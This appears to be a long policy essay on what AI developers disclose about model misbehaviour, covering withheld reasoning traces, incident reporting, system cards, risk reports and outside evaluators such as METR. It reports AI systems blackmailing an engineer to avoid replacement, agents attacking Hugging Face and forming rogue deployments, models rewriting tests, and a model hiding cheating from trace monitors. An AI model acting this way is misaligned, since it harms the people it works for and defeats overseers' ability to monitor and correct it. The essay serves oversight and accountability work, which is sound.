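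Customers also lose a way to find faults. In 2025, Google replaced the raw traces in its AI Studio tool with summaries, and developers who had used the traces for debugging objected. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google, who replied that "the value is clear, there are use cases that require them".

Defences against copying can also obstruct people who test models. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive requests aimed at a narrow ability, but a researcher who runs one task 30,000 times to find a rare fault produces similar traffic. The US agencies advised developers to secretly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, but to inform legitimate researchers. If a developer mistook a researcher for a copier, the researcher could unknowingly publish false results.

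Hiding traces only partly protects against copying, as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) showed in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. Developers can still reasonably keep complete traces from the public, because the public includes copiers, but they need a better reason to keep them from an evaluator bound by contract not to share them.

### Legal exposure and the incentive not to look

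*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) acknowledges that reporting safety problems can damage a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. Competition law can also make developers wary of sharing information with one another. These risks are real, but disclosing almost any unflattering fact carries them, so a company could use them to justify hiding every fault it finds.

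The same paper warns that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Charnock and colleagues are similarly concerned that a company may examine its internal practices less closely if it must publish what it finds.

But companies can have a reason not to test for dangers even when nobody requires them to publish the results, because a company that never tests leaves no results that could be used against it in court. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that companies have sometimes lost court cases because their internal documents discussed a danger. One of its examples is *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a California case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a collision, in which the company's own crash tests helped the plaintiffs. The paper proposes requiring developers to document their risks and let outsiders scrutinise the documents.

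If companies have to report only the risks they happen to find, those that don't look have an advantage. Requiring companies to run specified tests and report the results removes much of that advantage, though a company could still run the tests badly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which summarises an expert workshop, suggests legal protection for developers that report risks early.

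There is little direct evidence that AI developers avoid investigating. It comes mainly from the disputed Reuters report that some people inside OpenAI resisted a wider investigation.

### Who could receive what

The table applies these reasons to ten kinds of information. Each cell shows the widest audience the reason allows, and a dash means the reason gives no grounds for withholding the information. Legal and reputational risk has no column because it would apply to every row.

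| Information | Trade secrets | Distillation | Theft or misuse | Leaked tests | Widest audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often a model misbehaves, and in how many runs | – | – | – | – | Public |
| What happened in an incident and what the developer changed | – | – | Public, after repairs | – | Public, after repairs |
| General account of alignment training | – | – | – | – | Public |
| Test questions and answers | – | – | Evaluator, if dangerous | Evaluator | Evaluator |
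| Full reasoning traces | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | – | Evaluator |
| Detailed workings of monitors and safeguards | Evaluator | – | Evaluator | – | Evaluator |
| Architecture, data recipe and training method | Evaluator | – | – | – | Evaluator |
| Exact computing power used internally | Evaluator | – | – | – | Evaluator |
| Passwords and keys that protect the weights | – | – | Nobody | – | Nobody |
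| A copy of a closed model's weights | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | – | Nobody |

Evaluators don't need a copy of the weights, because they can study them on the developer's computers. Customers' logs also raise privacy concerns, but a developer could remove names before an evaluator reads the logs and publish only totals. The arrangement also depends on evaluators being free to publish their conclusions, a freedom that developers sometimes dispute.

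### Does honesty cost more than silence?

A company that publishes its failures can look worse than one that says nothing. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model, placed in a fictional scenario, threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The result made headlines around the world. A month later, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Claude attracted the attention because Anthropic had looked for the problem and published what it found.

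OpenAI had released no system card for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Fortune reported criticism of this decision and of the thin safety documents for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4. Disclosing little therefore drew criticism too, but a missing document makes a less interesting news story than a model that threatens blackmail.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Representative Casar's August letter went to OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had announced incidents. But Senators Blumenthal and Hawley made inquiries within a week of the Reuters report on the wiki incident, which OpenAI had kept quiet. Both also asked about Hugging Face, so it is hard to say how much the concealment added to the pressure.

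Concealment harms a developer's reputation only if someone discovers it. Suppose exposure would do five times as much damage as disclosure. A developer that cared only about its reputation would stay silent whenever it put the chance of exposure below one in five. Misbehaviour inside a developer's own network is much less likely to come out than posts on a public wiki, so the temptation to hide it is greater.

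Developers would be penalized less for disclosing faults if the same measurements were published for all of them, because readers could see whether a fault was unusual. Anthropic made this comparison when it tested 16 models for blackmail. METR's survey of 44 cases from four developers likewise avoided singling out one company.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

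The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a separate government body investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

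AI developers could similarly report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot punish them, while incidents that harm outsiders would still lead to a public investigation. Anonymity would be harder to maintain than it is among many thousands of pilots, because so few companies train frontier models that rivals might guess which one had filed a report. The aviation scheme also relies on individuals who decide for themselves whether to report, whereas an AI engineer may need the company's permission.

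Voluntary reports cannot show how common an error is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. A confidential reporting scheme would spread warnings between developers, but the public would still need published rates of misbehaviour.

### Releasing weights is a separate question

The main argument against publishing a powerful model's weights is that the developer cannot take them back. CFG adds that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and that standard tests may not detect the change. It proposes releasing weights in tiers, with more openness for models whose developers can show that the risks are manageable.

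The companies behind the July letter replied that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Three days later, according to Willison, Anthropic repeated its concerns about cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments, and said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Open weights make independent research much easier, but they also give attackers permanent access to the model.

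Neither side's argument justifies hiding how a closed model behaves. Publishing a cheating rate doesn't give anyone a model to fine-tune or use in a cyberattack, and a developer that publishes a wrong figure can correct it the next day. Publishing the weights does not replace these figures, because most customers who download a model lack the time and computing power to run 30,000 tests on it.

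## What should a developer publish about its models and training?

Customers who cannot run 30,000 tests themselves depend on the results developers publish. Proposals for what developers should disclose have grown more specific since early 2025. METR first asked for policies, other researchers then asked for facts about internal deployment, and the latest proposals include the evidence behind claims that a model is safe.

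### Policies

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that labs should publish their policies on scaling up their models, disclosing dangerous capabilities, and limiting the risks of development and internal use. It did not want them to share everything, because transparency sometimes conflicts with security. Outsiders can't see whether a company follows its own policies, so METR also called for much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

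That June, METR published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, a post on the information that makes those risks visible. Its aim is narrower than the Transparency Index's.

Policies describe what a company intends to do. The public could not have learned from any policy, however detailed, that in June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting a test continue despite the agents' message board.

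### Facts about internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues list questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally. The questions apply to any model that does privileged work, even if customers can use it too, because a public model can corrupt a training run as easily as an unreleased one. The table summarises what Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose and how they would reduce the risks.

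| Category | What the developer would disclose | Risk | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, where they are more capable, how they score on tests of AI research, what share of computing power they use | Rivals learn the company's strategy or speed up their own work | Publish summaries, and delay details of a model's family |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without a person steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Rivals learn how the company works, and little human oversight attracts criticism | Describe uses in general terms, and give specifics to trusted third parties |
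| Safety mitigations | Which monitors and controls are in place, how staff tried to defeat them, how the models score on tests of misalignment | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn where the defences are weak | Publish redacted accounts, and send details through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits, who has access, how staff can raise concerns, how often the rules change | Weak procedures become public, and rivals use them to excuse their own | Publish summaries, and allow confidential reviews |

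Developers already answer some of these questions. Anthropic disclosed that it spent 24 hours stress-testing the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it widely inside the company, and that staff who used the model reported an average fourfold gain in productivity.

A developer could also list its internal safeguards, though this might be less comfortable. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If every developer published such a list, readers could see which companies deserve this criticism.

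Developers could put the answers in a system card, but they publish system cards when they release a model, and the cards may leave out internal work that didn't contribute to any particular product. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report, published every 90 days or whenever a developer's use of internal models changes significantly, whichever comes first. If little had changed, the company could mostly reaffirm its previous report. Charnock and colleagues don't specify what counts as a significant change, and they acknowledge that frequent reports could tempt companies to rush.

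A report every 90 days could easily have come too late in 2026, because OpenAI's warning signs began only about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The other trigger for a report is a change in how the company uses its models, so a change in their behavior alone would not prompt one.

For companies that can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities:

- which concerning behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
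- how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public ones
- which safety mitigations are in place
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

They chose these four items because the burden on companies would be small, but none of them covers what the company has found. A developer could answer all four without mentioning that its model rewrote tests during training. The full list does include scores on misalignment tests, and Charnock and colleagues also see value in disclosing recent internal incidents. Of the items they discuss, outsiders would learn the most about misbehaviour from these two.

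Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators could later compare the reports with events. Such comparisons may deter false statements, but they deter omissions much less.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, and people began to discuss how outsiders could verify commitments like these. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, replied that there is not yet enough to verify. Cotra was one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It concerns loss of control, the danger that people could no longer direct or stop AI systems. The argument has three premises:

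1. Companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove.
2. Reducing the risk durably will probably take shared technical standards, and nobody can discuss those properly without shared facts about the present danger, what companies do about it and how well that works.
3. Companies learn about one another's work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is difficult both socially and legally.

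Cotra concludes that developers and outside investigators should produce far more concrete evidence, and publish as much of it as they can.

The first premise is right about broad claims. No single experiment could refute a company's claim that the danger from its models is low, and when METR reviewed Anthropic's version of that claim, it could offer only its best guess. Narrower claims are easier to check. Once METR could read the transcripts, it corrected OpenAI's account of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

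Some risk reports also break a broad claim into smaller ones. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) has separate sections for claims such as "Weak Deception Capabilities on Complex Tasks", with the tests that support each one. It also cautions that Anthropic lacked high confidence in its "elicitation", meaning its efforts to get the model to show its full ability. An outsider could dispute such a claim by getting the model to perform better than it did in Anthropic's tests.

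But even if a developer reports an exact and accurate score on its alignment tests, readers may learn little about how the model behaves elsewhere. Cotra points out that training may simply have taught models to do well on those tests.

Cotra's second premise holds for only some standards. A standards body can require companies to keep complete logs before anyone knows how much the logs will reveal. It can also standardise reporting first and collect the facts afterwards. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes one such effort, STREAM, which sets out what companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons.

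A rule about how much monitoring is enough needs comparable measurements. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) gives an example. Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning traces than any other model available in October 2026, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. Anyone writing a standard for trace monitoring then would have lacked a basic fact about a leading model.

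The third premise has the least evidence. Cotra often talks to researchers at AI companies who read rivals' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how those rivals handle practical problems such as monitoring. This account is plausible, but it doesn't show how much companies learn in other ways, such as by hiring one another's staff.

Companies also filter what they publish. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. The employee said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and that the process influenced which projects people were willing to take on. This is one anonymous account of one company, but it would help explain Cotra's complaint that public documents rarely contain enough practical detail.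 If rivals depend on those documents, the filtering harms their safety work too.

Cotra's conclusion does not depend on the third premise, because scientists outside the companies need published evidence even if rival companies share information privately. Cotra expects these scientists to trade off safety and speed differently, because a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less from fast progress than company employees do.

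Published evidence also lets readers judge the evaluators. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods, but not its code or the prompts it gave to the AI agents that did most of the reading. Cotra tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". That overstates how much readers can see, because OpenAI kept many excerpts from the agents' reasoning out of the public version. But readers can still challenge METR's reasoning, which they could not do if it had published only a verdict.

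### Trying outsiders' methods on closed models

Independent safety researchers develop methods on open-weight models and seldom learn whether the results hold for the models that worry them most. In *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research*, Necula (2026) proposed in December that labs routinely report what they find when they apply these researchers' methods to their own models or look for phenomena the researchers have studied. Necula argues that researchers currently have to rely heavily on their own beliefs about what the field should study.

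In Vaid's research on cheating agents, a detector trained on Llama-3.1-8B gave weak signs that models treat an accepted cheat as permission, but only OpenAI can easily check this inside gpt-5.6-luna. OpenAI could train the same kind of detector, run the experiment and publish the result without releasing any weights. If the pattern did not appear, Vaid would know to look for another explanation.

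A useful report would name the model version, describe any changes to the method and give the number of runs. It should also include failed methods, because otherwise several research groups may spend months on something a lab already knows does not work at scale. Regular reports could cover tests that did not exist when a model came out, such as the one that revealed Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its traces.

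Necula expects a relatively small effort from labs to have an immense impact, but the effort is hard to predict. Repeating a behavioural test may take an afternoon, while a method for examining a small network's internal activity could need a lot of engineering before it works on a frontier model. Labs would also choose which methods to try and might favour those likely to give reassuring results. To limit this, independent researchers could draw up a public list of methods, and each lab could say which ones it had not tried.

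### What developers publish now

Developers now publish some of this information, but it is spread across several kinds of document. System cards contain the most measurements. The best ones state how many runs each result comes from, as OpenAI's did for the tests of whether GPT-6 Astra falsifies data labels.

Google's safety documents have become much more detailed. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google published the model's card weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance specialist called the card "meager". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has separate sections on outside testing and on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. It also covers internal use, and reports Google's finding that AI was not significantly speeding up its AI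 research from end to end, although some parts were becoming automated.

To interpret a model's test results, readers need to know how the developer trained the model and graded the tests. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a technical post on Google's models, is unusually clear about its grading. In its test for cheating, a model had to speed up a program, as measured by a timing script that the model could not edit, and an AI grader judged whether the model had cheated. AI graders also looked for misbehaviour in a sample of 50,000 anonymised user prompts, together with the model's reasoning and replies. The post warns that many of the cases they flagged are probably false alarms, so readers know not to treat the number of flags as a rate of misbehaviour.

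Readers of a risk report can see how much of its argument depends on a claim that looks weak. They can't do this with evidence the developer has withheld, but developers could at least state whether they have left out anything that matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents used inside four developers, opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have more reason to trust such a statement from an outside reviewer than from the company that made the redactions.

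Incident write-ups give the most detail about a single event, including the warnings that staff missed. They usually appear after something has gone wrong in public, and they can't show how common the behaviour is.

### Google's accidental penalty

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also describes a training mistake in a way other developers can use. In one run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for cheating to the model's reasoning trace. A model can avoid such a penalty by cheating less or by writing less about its cheating.

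Cheng quotes Google's comparison of the start and end of the run. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the traces, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned in its traces rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times in a sample from the start of training, and that cheating rose by the same 26%, to 1,260 times in an equal sample from the end. Silent cheats would rise from 112 to about 459, roughly four times as many. An engineer who watched only for suspicious words would see cheats fall from 888 to about 801 and think the problem was shrinking.

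The drop in suspicious words might have had a cause other than the penalty, so Google looked at a comparable run in which the reward process no longer had access to the traces. In that run, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

Google also disclosed that the run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a frontier model. The 26% and 61% are relative changes, and readers would need the starting rates to know how often the model cheated. Even so, any developer can now check its training records for the same pattern, in which the model talks less about cheating while its solutions show more signs of it. OpenAI has a particular reason to check, because it hasn't worked out why GPT-6 Astra sometimes tries to evade monitoring.

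In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) used the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The disclosure makes Google look careless about one small run, but it supports the policy with measurements that other companies can check.

### The same fault disclosed in two ways

The invented model that rewrites its tests can show the difference between a vague disclosure and a useful one. Suppose its developer catches it cheating during training, fixes the problem as well as it can and releases the model. The system card might contain this:

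> We observed rare instances of reward hacking during training. We have since added mitigations, and the released model performs substantially better on our internal evaluations.

This could be entirely true. But readers cannot tell whether "rare" means one attempt in 60 or one in a million, what the developer changed, or whether its evaluations included the situations in which the model cheated. The developer could instead write this, with figures that are also invented:

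> We sampled 20,000 coding attempts from the last month of reinforcement learning and found that the model rewrote or deleted tests in 312 of them (1.6%). It did so in 290 of the 2,000 attempts (14.5%) at tasks with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and in 22 of the other 18,000 (0.1%). An AI monitor flagged suspicious attempts, and engineers confirmed all 312 cases by reading the code. They also read 500 randomly chosen unflagged attempts and found no tampering. We suspect the cause was our reward, which depended only on whether the tests passed. To check this, we trained two small models, one with the faulty tasks and one without. On new faulty tasks, the first tampered in 15% of attempts and the second in 4%, but we have made this comparison only once. To try to fix the problem, we repaired the faulty tasks and now restore the original tests before scoring. We did not reward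 or penalise anything in the reasoning traces. The released model tampered in 4 of 30,000 attempts at faulty tasks it had not seen before. We do not know how often it tampers with customers' tests, and in 9% of the 30,000 attempts its trace mentioned that it might be in an evaluation. We looked only for changes to the tests, not for other dishonest ways to pass them. Our staff also used the model for three weeks before the fix. We have reviewed 40% of the code it changed in that time, and found and corrected two altered tests.

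A customer who reads this would know to check for broken tests before giving the model a task. A rival developer could check how many of its own training tasks are faulty and whether it also rewards its models only for passing tests. An outside evaluator would probably ask first about the 60% of code changes that nobody has reviewed.

Readers could also calculate how uncertain the figures are. With four cases in 30,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the released model's true rate on such tasks is about 1 in 27,500 to 1 in 2,900. The check of 500 unflagged attempts is less reassuring, because the monitor could still have missed tampering in up to 0.6% of all unflagged attempts, which would raise the overall rate during training from 1.6% to about 2.2%.

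The developer has not published its tasks, its reward code, its monitor's instructions or any raw traces, so a copier would learn very little from the disclosure. Preparing it took engineers' time, since they had to read at least 812 attempts by hand and train two extra models. It could also hurt the company's reputation, because a journalist would probably lead with the 14.5% figure. But other developers need that figure to decide which tasks to test first.

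## Can outside evaluators inspect what the public cannot see?

Readers of the invented disclosure above have to take the developer's word that engineers confirmed all 312 cases of tampering. An outside evaluator with deeper access could examine those cases, draw its own random sample of attempts, and question the staff who used the model for three weeks before the fix. It might then publish a judgement, such as that the figures are sound but the monitor misses more tampering than the company thinks. The developer's tasks, traces and reward code would stay confidential, and the public would get a conclusion from someone who had read them. The public would have to trust that the evaluator examined the right material, understood it and felt free to report what it found.

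### Why publication is not enough

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, and 47 co-authors made the case for this bargain in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. They argue that transparency alone cannot tell people how far to trust a frontier developer. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the relevant details confidential, and most readers would need an expert to interpret the rest. Leaving companies to assess their own results has gone badly in other industries.

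Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. Investors rely on an auditor to read a company's invoices for them. Brundage's group wants AI auditors to do a similar job by verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and comparing its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, since a model can do harm without ever reaching customers, as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack did.

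The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the organisation. At AAL-3, they assume even less, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company that would affect their findings. An AAL-1 auditor of the invented developer might read its account of the 312 cases. An AAL-2 auditor might examine the training records, and an AAL-4 auditor could establish that nobody had falsified them.

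Brundage's group recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. It considers the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no current audit can rule out that a developer has hidden something important. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in October 2025, it warned that its own practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

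Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from a larger market for audits. They also know from experience what evaluators cannot examine with current access. One of their recommendations would reduce evaluators' authority somewhat. Because a developer may change a model or its safeguards within days, they want evaluators to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

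### Four developers and their internal models

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had several of the features Brundage's group wanted at AAL-2. Between 16 February and 16 March, METR assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. Each company also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how quickly its models were improving.

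METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve. METR sent participants a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after hearing their comments. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find it and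 shut it down. It expected them to become substantially better at making rogue deployments robust in the following months.

OpenAI took part in this exercise, and the warning signs described earlier began to appear among its agents the month the report came out. METR had identified the danger at about the right time, but it had no power to make a company act on its warning.

METR acknowledges that any participant could leave silently at any time before approving the release of its non-public information. A report that names four companies therefore doesn't show whether a fifth started and dropped out. Participants could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the changes highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims, but readers cannot tell where.

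METR also wanted to stay on good terms with the companies. It contested relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between participants, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out claims it could not defend is ordinary caution, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss because an average across the four companies can hide weak monitoring at one of them.

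### Reviewing a developer's own argument

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR reached its own view of the danger. It also reviews the arguments in developers' risk reports, and developers have sometimes changed their arguments as a result. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the section on AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February report. In the first, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR updated its review to account for them. Because METR published both versions, readers can see what Anthropic had left out before an outsider objected.

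Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be widespread in a model's behaviour without being noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Each claim gives some protection if another is wrong. For example, a model with harmful goals may do little damage if it is bad at hiding them.

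Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

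The two organisations therefore agreed on the answer but disagreed about much of the reasoning. Limited capability is also the protection least likely to last, because developers work to make their models more capable. By 22 September, four weeks before its verdict on the July models appeared, METR had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included the examples withheld from the public version. Those examples lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring. Even an expert who read only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing METR to say this.

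Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, so they could catch a discrepancy between Anthropic's two accounts of its models, but not a mistake that appeared in both. Anthropic also had the right to redact or veto the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during the company's check before publication.

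A company's veto over publication can hide critical findings without making the published reports less reliable. Suppose an evaluator examines 100 developers, 20 of which have a serious fault, and detects the fault in 12. The other 88 get favourable reports, eight of which are wrong. If companies veto all 12 critical reports, the error rate among the favourable ones stays at about 9%, but the public sees 88 good results and no bad ones, and doesn't learn about the 12 faults the evaluator found. A right to withdraw silently from an evaluation has the same effect.

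### What the companies promised in September

Embedded evaluation would give outsiders access to more than documents. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome embedded evaluators. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later.

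Organisations that hoped to do the work replied with conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and the institute Brundage founded, published an open letter on 18 September. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter asked for the following:

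- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own risk assessors
- direct access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results, and protection from retaliation
- several evaluators in each company, with different specialities and points of view

Access to OpenAI's board of directors would have mattered in July, when the leaders handling the first response did not know about the agents' message board. An evaluator who had read about the message board in the monitoring alerts could have bypassed those leaders and told the directors.

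On the day of the letter, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Faculty's tasks, including attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

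### The argument over who may publish what

Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating with evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control, for fear of exposing trade secrets. The companies also worried that staff embedded in one lab might carry its methods to another. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

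Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. This doesn't quite match the terms of METR's 20 October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed even though the two had worked together for a year. METR expected different terms in future. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when the cuts are large.

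The fear of leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed, but they failed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near misses. An evaluator who works on the developer's own computers holds less sensitive data that attackers could steal.

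Two other precautions under discussion could weaken the evaluations. One would have a developer's employees watch the embedded team. An engineer with a complaint about safety would be less likely to talk to an evaluator in front of a colleague. The other would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at a second lab at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also make it harder to notice when one company's monitors miss something that another's catch. Trade secrets can also be evidence of risk. For example, the way a developer rewards its models may be a trade secret and also the reason they cheat.

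On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied six people with equipment and workspace, and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, so Amodei's promise holds for the conclusions but not for all the evidence behind them.

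Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face. By then, Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. METR's *Updates* says that, under OpenAI's new arrangements, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and that they reported in October finding several new vulnerabilities.

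METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, also published that month, divides such evaluators' work into three parts. For alignment, they would analyse a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might have suppressed evidence of something worse. For control, they would ask whether internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught. Third, they would examine how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Google's accidental penalty shows why the question about training matters, and only someone with the training records could find a case like it.

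### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR published its first results from the new, closer access on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so the project began before the September promises. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

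Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the increase, perhaps 80%, to AI, but were very uncertain about that share. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, since a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run.

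Including the unreleased models' scores made a lasting increase in pace look more plausible than a single jump. METR also learned the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which outsiders can't determine from public launches alone.

But the public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the missing items hard to describe without revealing them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's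 work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

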